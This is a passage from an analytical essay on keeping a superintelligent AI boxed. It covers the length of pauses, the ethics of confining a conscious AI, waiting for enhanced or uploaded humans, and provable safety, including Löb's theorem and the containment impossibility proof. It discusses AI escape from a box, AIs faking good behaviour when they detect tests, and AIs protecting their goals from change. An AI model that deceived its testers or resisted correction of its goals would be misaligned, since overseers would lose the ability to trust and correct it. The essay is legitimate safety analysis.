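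| Ban, with one AI still boxed | No end date | Bills in the US and UK, without government support in September 2026 | 77% | Los Angeles Times; Stan |

Pauses of weeks or months hardly change the odds when the alternative is decades away. Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is scathing about the 14-day wait for a similar reason. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a dangerous level of ability, so the waits would total 84 days. He had earlier objected "You need to stop the car!" when comparing Amodei's policy to driving more slowly through fog near the Grand Canyon.

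Amodei might answer that he wants time for better security, monitoring and testing, some of which takes only weeks, rather than for enhanced humans or a mathematical proof. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports his view that a slower pace is worthwhile only if companies use it for such work. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff into safety and security, according to Diario TI. If that makes safer designs arrive sooner, it raises *a*, which the table leaves unchanged. Amodei also favours checkpoints, where a model that reaches a certain level of ability must meet a matching safety standard before it goes further. A checkpoint has no fixed length, so it could become a long pause if nobody can meet the standard.

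The work people do during a pause matters as much as its length. If the ten-year pause also stopped all work on the alternative, the chance would fall to 21 percent, slightly worse than with no pause, because the AI already in the box would have ten more years to get out. Halting all research would therefore be a mistake for people who already had a boxed superintelligence, though not for people who had yet to build one.

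The rival-builder argument applies again to every proposal that depends on consent. Amodei thinks self-regulation is not enough because a single company that doesn't comply could endanger the public, and he wants compliance to be compulsory, as it is in aviation and medicine. When his own company delays, it sacrifices part of a lead that is only months long, but *r* barely changes unless the others wait too.

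### A prisoner who may be conscious

A long wait also raises a moral problem. If the boxed AI is conscious and has interests, its keepers are imprisoning it indefinitely for something it has not done. At the speed Vinge imagined, 30 years for the humans would be 30 million years for the AI. People would not accept such treatment of a human being, and running on a computer doesn't obviously make a mind's suffering count for less. Barrett and Baum note that a superintelligence might matter morally in itself, but they take no position on whether it does.

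Uncertainty about whether the AI is conscious weakens this objection but doesn't remove it, because even a 10 percent chance of imprisoning someone for millions of years is serious. There is also a practical danger. A gatekeeper who comes to believe that the confinement is unjust has a reason to end it, and no rule against listening to the AI will remove that reason.

People usually defend boxing an AI by comparing it to quarantine. Governments sometimes confine people who have done nothing wrong but carry a dangerous infection, and most people think this is justified if the danger is grave and no milder measure would prevent it. A superintelligence whose goals are unknown could do more harm than any infection. If it can reason about morality, it can presumably see why people who can't check its goals would hesitate to release it.

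But a quarantine should be no harsher than necessary, the authorities should keep reviewing whether it is still needed, and it should end. Keepers can meet the first condition fairly well by stopping the computer between conversations, so that the AI experiences none of the waiting. Slowing the computer down, as Chalmers suggested, would also shorten the wait for the AI. An AI that runs for ten minutes a week experiences less than nine hours a year in its box, and has less time to plan. Some people will still feel that a life consisting only of interrogations is a poor one to give anybody.

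The comparison with quarantine also fails in a way that favours the AI, because nobody creates a patient in order to quarantine them, but the builders of a boxed superintelligence create a mind knowing they will have to confine it. If they think it is likely to be conscious, they have a reason not to build it until they know how to release it safely. Once it exists, the danger to everyone else can justify confining it while people look for a safe way to release it, but its keepers then owe it an honest effort to find one.

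## Waiting for enhanced or uploaded humans

Keepers who owe a boxed AI an honest effort to release it safely need someone who can tell when release is safe. One proposal is to wait for humans intelligent enough to judge whether the AI is trustworthy or to design a safe one themselves. These might be people with augmented intelligence or uploaded humans. Until then, the keepers would leave the AI in its box, or governments would stop anyone from building it.

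Smarter gatekeepers should be harder to fool, as the chess matches against Leela and Jones and colleagues' experiment suggest. But a superintelligence might be as far above an enhanced gatekeeper as Leela is above a grandmaster. Enhanced humans would probably do more good as researchers than as gatekeepers, because someone who designs a safe AI doesn't have to outwit an AI that already exists.

### From Vinge to Benson-Tilsen

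In 1993, Vinge thought augmentation might come more easily than AI because it starts from minds that already work. He was thinking largely of people who team up closely with computers. He also saw a danger in augmentation, since humans have evolved to regard competition as deadly and a few enhanced individuals could become a sinister elite.

Many people now work all day with AI systems, which is roughly the kind of augmentation Vinge described. It is of limited use to keepers because the extra intelligence belongs to the AI, and keepers who use one AI to judge another have to trust the one they use. Recent advocates of augmentation therefore want to make people themselves more intelligent. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called for a worldwide halt to work on superintelligence in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone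 Dies*. Yudkowsky has suggested using such a halt to augment human intelligence.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024) surveys ways to do this. He believes that making advanced AI go well requires solving philosophical problems that nobody alive can solve in the few decades available, so he wants many people whose abilities are seven standard deviations above the average. That would be an IQ of 205, on a scale where the average is 100 and a standard deviation is 15 points. About one person in a trillion would reach this level by chance, and only about 100 billion people have ever lived.

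Benson-Tilsen calls this the only way forward for humanity. That is a strong claim, given that he labels the numbers in his article's summary table as made up. It assumes that today's researchers will fail and that much cleverer ones would succeed, and nobody has tested either assumption. He has little interest in small improvements. Ending lead poisoning, for example, would be well worth doing but would hardly raise the maximum level of human intelligence. *FAQ why not develop weak human intelligence amplification* argues that the hard part is finding good reason to think a method raises general intelligence at all, and that a method with such support can probably be taken much further.

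Benson-Tilsen describes a general reason for doubt, which he calls Algernon's law. If a simple change to the brain would have made our ancestors smarter without a drawback, it would probably have evolved already, so any change that remains is likely to have one. He replies that some of the old drawbacks no longer matter. For example, a brain that burns more energy is hardly a burden now for people who have plenty of food. Deliberate selection can also be much stronger than natural selection was.

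### Choosing among embryos

Parents who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often have several embryos and must decide which to transfer to the womb. A laboratory can take a few cells from each, read the DNA and calculate a polygenic score, which predicts a trait from many genetic variants at once:

*S* = *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*ₘ*x*ₘ.

Here *x*ᵢ is the number of copies of variant *i* that the embryo carries (0, 1 or 2), and *b*ᵢ is the estimated effect of one copy. Nearly all of these effects are tiny, and researchers estimate them by comparing the DNA of very large numbers of people. The parents then choose the embryo with the highest score.

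The average gain in IQ points, compared with picking an embryo at random, is roughly

*c*(*n*) × 15 × √(*R*²/2).

*R*² is the share of the variation in IQ between people that the score accounts for. It is divided by two because embryos with the same parents vary genetically only about half as much as strangers do. *c*(*n*) is the number of standard deviations by which the best of *n* random draws from a bell curve exceeds the average.

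Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom published the best-known estimates in 2014. They assumed that predicted IQ varies between embryos with a standard deviation of 7.5 points, which would require a genetic score that accounts for half the variance in IQ. Benson-Tilsen cites an existing score that accounts for just over 12 percent, which reduces the standard deviation to about 3.7 points.

| Embryos | *c*(*n*) | Gain on Shulman and Bostrom's assumption | Gain with a 12 percent score |
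|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 | 11.9 |

Going from 10 embryos to 1,000 only about doubles the gain, and many couples get fewer than ten usable embryos from a round of IVF. The figures in the last column are also too high. A score predicts differences between strangers partly because people with certain variants tend to have grown up in certain kinds of home, which does not differ between embryos of one couple. Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated in 2019 that selection with the technology of the time would gain about 2.5 IQ points on average.

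Small gains could still matter if everybody had them, because raising a whole population's IQ by 5.7 points would roughly triple the share of people above 145. But if IQ follows a bell curve, the world already has about 11 million such people, so tripling that number would help only if a shortage of them is what holds safety research back. The increase is also about a twentieth of the 105 points that Benson-Tilsen wants.

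Larger gains would require repeated selection. Shulman and Bostrom considered growing sperm and eggs from embryonic stem cells, so that a laboratory could breed several generations without raising any children. They estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos in each generation would raise IQ by up to 65 points after five generations and up to 130 after ten. Biologists have made working eggs and sperm from mouse stem cells, but doing the same with human cells is much harder.

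Benson-Tilsen is most optimistic about this family of methods, known as germline engineering. A genetic score that accounts for 12 percent of the differences in IQ has a correlation with IQ of about 0.35. A person whose genome is ten standard deviations above average on the score should therefore be more than three standard deviations above average in IQ, a gain of about 50 points. He thinks laboratories could produce such a genome in a few months for very roughly $100,000, if they learn to make cultured cells go through the kind of division that produces eggs and sperm. The main obstacle is that the cell also needs the right chemical marks on its DNA to develop into a healthy child, and biologists do not fully understand how to provide them.

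His arithmetic assumes that the variants' effects still add up at ten standard deviations above average on the score. They may not, because researchers measured those effects in existing people, none of whom scores anywhere near that high. Even if they do, the gain of 50 points is less than half of his target. To gain 105 points from the same selection, he would need a score that accounts for about half of the differences in IQ, as Shulman and Bostrom assumed. Any mistake would also fall on a child who had not consented, though Benson-Tilsen answers that parents could use the same methods to make the child unusually healthy.

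*SFF's HSEE grant round human intelligence amplification*, a list of projects for funders, favours genetic selection partly because the technology would be worth having to prevent disease even if it did nothing about AI. It concedes that genetic selection can benefit only future children and is harder to improve by trial and error, since the child has to grow up before anyone can tell whether a method produced a better philosopher.

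That wait is the main objection to the approach. A commenter on *New cause area human intelligence amplification* points out that an enhanced child born today would take at least 20 to 25 years to become an active researcher, by which time advanced AI may have been around for a decade. The post argues that speeding up augmentation by ten years still reduces the risk if advanced AI takes 40 or 50 years to arrive. Another commenter, who spent years on augmentation before switching to AI safety, agrees with Benson-Tilsen that germline engineering could do a lot over several generations, but does not think there is time for even one.

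### Editing adults and wiring brains

Enhanced adults could start work much sooner. One method would edit helpful variants into the brain cells of a living person. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic estimate is a gain of at most two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points, because many of the relevant genes act in childhood and many cells would never receive the edits. The editing tools also damage DNA. According to an answer to *What does LessWrong/EA think of human intelligence*, a few hundred edits to one cell might be enough in an embryo, whereas an adult would need edits in billions of cells. Existing gene-editing treatments mostly correct a single gene in blood or liver cells, which are far easier to reach than brain cells.

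Brain implants have let paralysed people operate computers, but giving someone a new way to communicate is different from making them think better. Benson-Tilsen estimates that an implant would probably need more than a million connections to greatly improve problem-solving, while current ones have fewer than 10,000 and kill more neurons than they record. He also doubts that anyone knows what a computer should send to a brain to help it think. He therefore prefers linking distant parts of one person's brain, or the brains of two people, because living neurons at both ends could learn to use the connection.

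An implant would also be a new channel through which the AI could influence its gatekeeper. A reader of *Biological superintelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recalled the villain in *Spider-Man 2* whose mechanical arms take control of him. The example is fictional, but people who have carefully isolated an AI's computer would be unwise to connect another computer to the gatekeeper.

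### Hanson's uploads

In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) considered what would happen if computers became as powerful as the human brain before anyone knew how to program intelligence. He thought people might then copy an existing brain, much as programmers who understand a program's language can move it to a new type of computer without understanding what the program does. They would need a good model of how each small unit of the brain responds to its neighbours, and a record of every unit's state and connections in one particular brain. A computer that ran the model from that record would respond as that person does.

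Uploads would differ from other people mainly because anyone with the hardware could copy them. Hanson imagines an upload who works as a contract lawyer and agrees to a copy whenever the copy could earn enough to find life worth living. The copy can borrow the price of its own hardware and start work at once, with no childhood or training. If even a few lawyers reason like this, they keep copying until wages fall close to the lowest any of them will accept. A large share of contract lawyers could then be copies of one person. Hanson expected total wealth to rise, and recommended accepting uploads, or at worst taxing them, rather than trying to delay or segregate them.

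Copying also makes uploads attractive to people who want to wait for a safe AI. They could choose ten researchers they trust, copy each of them a hundred times and run the copies faster than ordinary brains. Gwern's *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* examines the value of this speed, starting with a room from a Japanese cartoon in which a year passes for every day outside. The room is surprisingly useless, because the people in it age, run out of supplies and cannot ask anyone outside a question. Uploads would avoid most of these problems because they would not age, could consult the outside world and could switch to another task while they waited for a reply.

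Steps that faster thinking doesn't speed up would still limit how quickly a project could finish. Suppose a safety project needs 27 years of thinking and three years of laboratory work. At 365 times human speed, the thinking takes 27 days, but the whole project still takes just over three years. At five times human speed, the project takes more than eight years. Design work that needs few experiments would benefit most, which is encouraging if the hard part of AI safety is as philosophical as Benson-Tilsen believes.

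### Scan, reconstruct, simulate

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom wrote a detailed roadmap for whole brain emulation, the technical name for uploading, in 2008. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) reviews the progress since then and keeps the roadmap's distinction between simulation and emulation. A simulation only has to produce the same outputs as the brain, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes. The report counts a chatbot trained on someone's diary as a simulation. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out, the chatbot would probably invent one, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that it had none.

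To scan a brain, technicians preserve it with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. This destroys the brain, so a volunteer would have to die. Software then reconstructs the connectome, the brain's wiring diagram, by tracing every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. Programmers then write an equation for how each neuron responds to its inputs and run all the equations together.

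The wiring diagram lacks some of the numbers these equations need, such as the strength of each connection. Researchers try to estimate them from recordings of living brains, but nobody has recorded more than 90 percent of an animal's neurons at once with enough detail to see each one fire. In the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only about 300 neurons, the best recordings cover about half.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring diagram | Simulation | Source |
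|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | About 300 | Complete, for about ten worms | Basic behaviours | Zanichelli and colleagues |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Complete, for a female brain and a male nervous system | Feeding and grooming circuits | Zanichelli and colleagues |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, with about 120,000 neurons | Parts of the brain | Zanichelli and colleagues |
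| Human | About 86 billion | About one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 percent of the brain | Feasibility tests with simplified neurons | Zanichelli and colleagues |

The human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as the fly's. People have fully corrected the tracing of only 104 of the roughly 16,000 cells in the human sample. Simulations of mammal brains have grown faster than the maps. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* describes a model of the mouse cortex with nearly ten million neurons on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics chips at 1/120 of normal speed. But they had to guess the wiring from a scan of one researcher's brain that was far too coarse to show single cells. Their simulation shows that a computer can handle as many neurons as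 a human brain has, but it provides very little evidence about whether the computer would think like a human brain.

In *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026), the leader of the 2025 review reports that the cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 in small animals today. At that price, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. To map one for about a billion dollars, researchers would have to cut the cost to one cent per neuron. That is a 10,000-fold reduction, and the previous 165-fold reduction took some four decades. There is some hope of reaching that price, because much of the cost has been human labour, and a tracing program that Google released in 2025 cuts the work of correcting errors by a factor of about 80. New chemical methods also swell the tissue enough for cheaper light microscopes to show the connections.

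Schons expects a convincing emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons in three to eight years, a mouse brain in the 2030s and a human brain by the late 2040s, for tens of billions of dollars. He calls these dates optimistic and says the human emulation could take 20 to 50 years longer. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also puts a human emulation a few decades away. Meanwhile, brain models are attracting funding. In November 2026, The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* reported a plan to train a model of the human brain on data collected over five years. Unless that model reproduces the brain's internal causes as well as its outputs, it will be a simulation in the review's terms.

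### A fruit fly in March 2026

On 7 March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a brain that could produce several behaviours, and the next day wrote that it had uploaded a fruit fly. Its video shows a virtual fly that walks, cleans its head, turns towards a smell and eats. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the model has more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million connections, and controls a body in a physics simulator.

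The model's wiring comes from a real fly, but much of the rest is estimated or assumed. Троицкий вариант — Наука's *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in a Russian science newspaper, explains how a research group at Berkeley turned the fly's wiring diagram into a working model in 2024. The group estimated the strength of each connection from the number of contacts between the two cells, and used another program's predictions of which chemical each cell releases. It gave every neuron the same firing threshold and timing, because nobody can measure these for each cell. When the researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the signal spread to the neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts. They tested the model's predictions in living flies and found that some were right and some were wrong. This is a real scientific result, but it concerns one reflex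 in a simulated brain that cannot learn.

Eon also had to connect the brain to a body. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, admits in Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* that the company could not trace the real motor neurons because nobody had scanned the fly's body. Kenneth Hayworth, who heads the Brain Preservation Foundation and advised Eon privately, said the company ignored his most important advice, which was not to claim an upload without very good evidence. Hanson, another Eon adviser, reposted Hayworth's comment. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, wants researchers to agree on definitions and tests before anyone makes such claims.

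A paper called *The digital sphinx* tests whether a worm's brain could control a fly's body. According to a reviewer, the researchers trained this deliberately absurd model until it imitated natural behaviour convincingly. If training can make the wrong brain move a body properly, a lifelike video is weak evidence that the brain is right. People who hope to consult an uploaded human would face a worse form of this problem, because fluent conversation is now easy to produce without any brain.

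### Do the values come with the human?

*Biological superintelligence* gives the main argument for both routes. If superhuman minds that began as human ones arrive before artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can match people at most intellectual work, there would be no need to give an AI good values or keep it under control. People have long experience of judging one another and can choose individuals with a good record to enhance or upload. Benson-Tilsen adds that genetic methods start from an ordinary human brain and childhood, which leaves less to get wrong than building a mind from scratch.

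Some humans have the values of tyrants, though, and intelligence doesn't guarantee wisdom. The people now racing to build advanced AI are highly intelligent, and many of them believe it could be catastrophic. If augmentation became common, their successors would be more intelligent too. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), Benson-Tilsen expects augmentation to reduce the risk from AI overall, but he invites counterarguments and allows that he might talk himself out of working on it. The effect depends heavily on what enhanced people choose to do, and nobody can ensure that an enhanced child born in 2030 will choose to work on AI safety.

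Uploading might also fail to preserve a person's values. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo whose author worked on it with an AI model, distinguishes how neurons respond within seconds from how they change over hours and days. Researchers understand the fast processes fairly well but know much less about the slow ones, which produce learning and memory. Most emulation projects leave the slow processes out. Antidepressants, stress and lack of sleep all act on them, so an upload with slightly wrong rules for these processes might resemble a person who had been on a strong drug for months. In the worst case, according to the memo, the upload might be "effectively drunk or insane".

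Benson-Tilsen thinks the parts of the brain most involved in values are also the hardest to copy, because their cells are more varied than those of the cortex. Engineers would fill in many details by trial and error until the upload seemed to work. The upload could then pass every test in its first week and still drift from the original person's values over the following year. Bostrom's objection to judging a boxed AI by its behaviour applies here, because an upload that feared being switched off would have a strong reason to act normal.

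Copying adds a slower kind of drift. Hanson expected uploads who were keen to copy themselves to outnumber the others and spread their values. A government that allowed only a few copies could prevent this, but whoever controlled the copying would hold a great deal of power. Theft is another risk, and a trusted safety researcher would be an obvious target. Hanson feared that a pirate who obtained one copy of a skilled worker could make millions more and torture them into working as slaves.

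An upload that ran a million times faster than its colleagues would be in much the same position as Vinge's prisoner, but the first uploads would probably be far slower. The memo estimates that each would need 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100s, which are advanced AI chips, at a cost of about $40,000 an hour. It could run at perhaps only five times human speed, because thousands of chips have to exchange signals after each tiny step of simulated time. The slower speed would make the first uploads easier to supervise but much less useful. An hour of upload work would cost $8,000 at that speed, about 40 times the memo's figure for a skilled human.

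The memo even questions whether an upload would be more trustworthy than an AI, since developers can inspect an AI's inner workings in detail and will have tested it far more. This argument underrates what friends and colleagues know about a person after decades, but it is stronger against the emulations that Schons expects first. He thinks researchers will have to combine data from many brains, so the first human emulation will be generic, preserving nobody's memories or personality. Nobody would have known such an emulation for decades, and its designers could not point to a trusted person whose values it shares.

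Uploads may also be people who deserve protection. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) argues that they would be conscious. He imagines engineers replacing a brain's neurons one at a time with perfect electronic substitutes, while the person behaves exactly as before and reports no change. If consciousness vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron would have to end it, which is hard to believe. If it faded gradually, the person would be badly wrong about their own experience while still reasoning normally, which Chalmers also finds implausible. He concludes that consciousness would most likely remain throughout. If so, keeping uploads at work in a guarded computer means confining human beings, which raises all the moral problems of boxing an AI.

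The upload might not be the same person as the volunteer. If the scan left the original alive, most people would say that the original was still the person and the upload was a copy, and it is not clear why destroying the original should change that. Chalmers leans towards thinking that he would survive a destructive upload, but would hesitate before trying it. Keepers need only the volunteer's judgment and values, so they do not have to settle this question, but it matters to the volunteer, who would die in the procedure if Chalmers is wrong.

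### Helping AI along by accident

Research on either route could bring dangerous AI closer. Benson-Tilsen is most worried about emulation, because AI developers might learn from a partly successful project how to build a powerful mind that has no human values. Such a mind could also grow without limit, unlike an enhanced human brain, which has to fit inside a skull. The memo very roughly estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring AI forward by only about a day, because neuroscience contributes little to AI progress and emulation is a small part of neuroscience.

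These views are compatible. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and a field that small is unlikely to change the course of AI or produce an uploaded human soon. If governments spent enough to bring uploads forward by decades, the field would no longer be so small, and Benson-Tilsen's worry would be much more serious. Genetic selection carries less of this risk, since knowing which variants go with high IQ gives almost no information about how to program a computer.

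### The dates

The memo's author expects AGI within 20 years and probably within five to ten. Other writers think it could take much longer. AGI is also less capable than superintelligence, though superintelligence might follow quickly.

| Event | Estimated date | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AGI | Probably 2031 to 2036, and by 2046 at the latest | *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* |
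| A child born in 2027 after embryo selection becomes a researcher | 2047 to 2052 or later | *New cause area human intelligence amplification* |
| First human emulation, of no one in particular | Late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later | Schons |
| Upload of a chosen person | Later still | Schons |

On these estimates, both routes arrive at least a year after AGI, and more likely a decade or more after it. The child in the table would also be only a few IQ points cleverer than a sibling. Someone with Benson-Tilsen's 50 extra points would come later, because the 20 to 25 years start only after biologists have solved the problem of the chemical marks. Adult gene editing and implants could in principle be faster, but nobody has a method that would justify estimating a date. A boxed AI might speed up any of this work if its keepers were willing to use what it told them.

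People who wait for enhanced or uploaded humans therefore need a box that holds for decades or a halt to AGI development that lasts as long, and they need their rivals to stay halted too. The memo's author sees little use for uploads during the arrival of AGI unless governments agree on a worldwide moratorium, and thinks such an agreement is unlikely. Benson-Tilsen accepts that a child takes a long time to grow up, but thinks there is probably enough time. He also argues in reply that delaying AGI helps only if people have something to wait for.

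## Waiting for a provably friendly AI

Enhanced or uploaded researchers would be useful mainly because they might design an AI that is safe to release, but ordinary researchers could also try. Gatekeepers would then keep the existing AI boxed while they waited for a design with a mathematical proof of its key safety properties. With such a proof, nobody would have to judge the new AI by its behaviour, which an AI can fake when it detects a test.

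### Goals that survive every rewrite

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, used "Friendly AI" for systems that make real-world plans and whose actions benefit humans without harming them. He meant the term to apply however advanced the systems become. He therefore ruled out any solution that relies on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false, because such a solution would fail in the long run. He also thought it prudent to assume that people cannot constrain an AI by force, so his Friendly AI has to be safe without a box.

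As Alex_Altair notes, the book is more about how to build a goal system than about which goals to put in it. An AI that can improve itself will rewrite its own code, perhaps many times. Its goals have to survive every rewrite, and the AI would normally try to preserve them. Omohundro (2008) argued that such a system will take great care over any change to itself, because if it altered its goals by mistake, its future actions would fail to serve its present goals. Yudkowsky (2006), in a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, made the same point by saying that he would not knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he does not now want people to die. An AI with bad goals would protect them just as carefully.

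An AI that wants to keep its goals could still corrupt them by accident. If each rewrite of its code has a one in a million chance of corrupting the goals, they have only a 37 percent chance of surviving a million rewrites. Testing can hardly show that the chance is much lower, because that would take millions of trials, just as it would take millions of refusals to show that a gatekeeper is reliable enough. Yudkowsky therefore suggested that an AI might use proof to check changes to its own code, much as engineers do with chip designs. Engineers can't patch a chip with 155 million transistors after they have made it, so they prove the design correct and have a computer check the proof. The computer can check ten billion steps as reliably as ten, whereas a human reader would miss something.

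### Löb's obstacle

Suppose an AI acts only when it has proved, by a fixed set of rules, that the action is safe. Before building a faster successor that uses the same rules and policy, it tries to prove that whatever the successor does will be safe.

The AI can prove that the successor will act only after finding a proof of safety. To complete the argument, it also needs the principle that if the rules prove an action safe, the action is safe. A theorem that the mathematician Martin Löb published in 1955 shows that no consistent set of rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove this principle for every statement, even though it seems obvious for good rules. Rules that could do so could prove every statement, including false ones, and would therefore be inconsistent.

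Let *P* be any statement, such as "opening this valve is safe", and suppose the AI has accepted that if the rules prove *P*, then *P* is true. It can then reason as follows:

1. Logicians know how to write sentences that refer to themselves. Let *L* be the sentence "If the rules prove *L*, then *P* is true."
2. Suppose the rules prove *L*. Checking a proof is mechanical, so the rules also prove that they prove *L*. Combining this with *L* itself, they prove *P*. So if the rules prove *L*, they prove *P*.
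3. The AI has accepted that if the rules prove *P*, then *P* is true. So if the rules prove *L*, then *P* is true.
4. The conclusion of step 3 is exactly what *L* states, so the AI has now proved *L*.
5. The rules therefore do prove *L*, and by step 3, *P* is true.

The argument works for any *P*, so the AI could use it to prove that opening the valve is safe even if opening it would flood the building.

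An AI that reasons soundly therefore cannot have blanket trust in its own rules, or in a successor that uses them. It can trust a particular proof once it has seen it, but then it has to inspect every decision before the successor acts, which defeats the purpose of building something cleverer. It could also give the successor slightly weaker rules, because a stronger system can prove that a weaker one is reliable. But that successor could trust only a still weaker one, so each generation would lose some mathematical ability and the line of successors would eventually end.

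People outside the AI are in a better position to check the first AI's design, because they can assume that the rules of arithmetic are sound, as mathematicians do. They would still have to decide which successors it may build, because by its own standard of proof it could never approve one that reasons as powerfully as itself.

### Agents that trust themselves

In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff found two ways around the obstacle. One is an endless series of systems, each of which trusts the next on a condition that it can confirm in every case but cannot prove in general, which blocks Löb's argument. The drawback is that every system in the series also believes that standard set theory contains a contradiction somewhere. The other solution makes trust depend on an unspecified number that drops by one with each generation. The designers know that the number can be as large as they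 like, but the AI cannot prove that it is above zero. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff offered both as technical demonstrations and did not suggest building either.

Reasoning with probabilities may be a better solution, because Löb's theorem does not apply to it, as Stuart Armstrong pointed out in the same year. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI described a "logical inductor", a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements long before it can prove them. It treats each probability as a price, and adjusts the prices so that no trader with limited computing power could make unlimited profits at limited risk. They proved that such a program learns to trust its own future beliefs. It also comes to assign a high probability to the claim that its rules of proof will not produce a contradiction within any length of proof that it can specify. This is close to the self-trust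 that Löb's theorem rules out for a reasoner that requires certainty. However, the program is much too slow to use, and it forms beliefs but does not choose actions.

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) studied self-trust in agents that do choose actions. They say that an agent's properties "tile" if the agent is not motivated to change them over time. Their simplest theorem concerns an agent that decides in one calculation what it would do in every possible situation. The theorem assumes that the agent's success depends only on what it does, not on how it thinks. For any plan that involves self-modification, there is then an equally good plan that produces the same behaviour without it, so the agent never has a positive reason to modify itself.

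Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because no real agent can plan for everything at once, and one that did would have no later decisions to trust. They also prove a theorem about an agent that makes one decision at a time, but they have to assume, roughly, that the agent believes its own decisions are good. They describe the results as mathematical sketches, far from practical advice. Neither theorem rules out changes the agent is indifferent to, or shows that the agent's properties were good in the first place.

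### A program that does harm only if it halts

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) proves that no program can correctly determine, for every other program and input, whether running that program on that input would harm humans. This well-known argument seems to rule out proofs of safety altogether.

The proof relies on the halting problem. Some programs eventually stop and others run forever, and Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can always determine which will happen. If such a program existed, somebody could write a second program that uses the first to predict its own behavior and then does the opposite.

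Now take any program *T* and any input *I*, and write a new program, called HaltHarm, with two instructions:

1. Run *T* on *I*.
2. When *T* has finished, harm humans.

Running *T* harms nobody, because it is only a calculation with no connection to the outside world. HaltHarm reaches its second instruction only if *T* halts, so it is harmful exactly when *T* halts on *I*. A perfect harm-detector could therefore be used to determine whether *T* halts. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so there can be no perfect harm-detector.

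For example, suppose *T* checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. Mathematicians have suspected since the eighteenth century that no such number exists, but nobody has proved it. The harm-detector would have to settle whether one exists to classify this short program.

Alfonseca and colleagues also cite Rice's theorem, which extends the result to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. They conclude that people might not even be able to tell when a superintelligence has arrived.

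### What the theorem leaves open

The proof is correct, but the paper's title overstates the result. The paper defines an AI as containable only if some strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict harm and lets it run otherwise. A box that stops every program doesn't qualify, because it also stops harmless ones. The theorem shows that no method can perfectly sort all programs into harmful and harmless, but this doesn't imply that any particular AI will get out of any particular box.

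A more modest checker could also answer "not proved". It could reject HaltHarm simply because it contains an instruction to harm humans. This would be a mistake when *T* never halts, but nobody needs to run HaltHarm. Similarly, people could refuse to release any AI whose builders have not supplied a proof of safety. They would sometimes turn away a safe AI, and the theorem means that no improvement in the checker can eliminate these mistakes. The AI already in the box might be safe but impossible to prove safe. A provably friendly AI would then be a different AI, and building it might not help the one in the box.

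Alfonseca and colleagues considered the idea of restricting which programs people run. Engineers already prove the correctness of some safety-critical software, for example in train scheduling. But according to the paper, such methods can't help with a superintelligence, because it would be written in a language that can express any computation and would take the state of the world as input. The point about languages is weak. Nearly every ordinary programming language can express any computation, yet people have proved the correctness of a compiler and the core of an operating system. Each proof only has to cover one program, not every program that someone could write in the same language.

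People can even prove limits on a program without understanding how it works. Suppose a short outer program runs an arbitrary program *T* for one second, passes on its answer if it is "yes" or "no", and otherwise prints "no". Nobody can predict in general what *T* will do, but the outer program will always print "yes" or "no". Such a proof would cover the low-bandwidth oracle's channel but not what happens after somebody reads the answer, where the paper's other point, about the state of the world, is much stronger.

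The paper's own example is the busy beaver, the program that writes the most symbols before it stops, out of all programs of a given size in a very simple language. No general method can identify busy beavers, but particular cases can be settled. In 2016 there were still about 40 programs with five internal states that nobody could prove would run forever. In 2024 an online collaboration settled all the five-state programs with a computer-checked proof, using special methods for different families of programs and individual arguments for the hardest cases. Six-state programs remain unsolved, so a slightly larger program can be far harder to analyse. People who want a proof about a superintelligence would be wise to design the system from the start so that it can be analysed.

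### A heating controller with a proof

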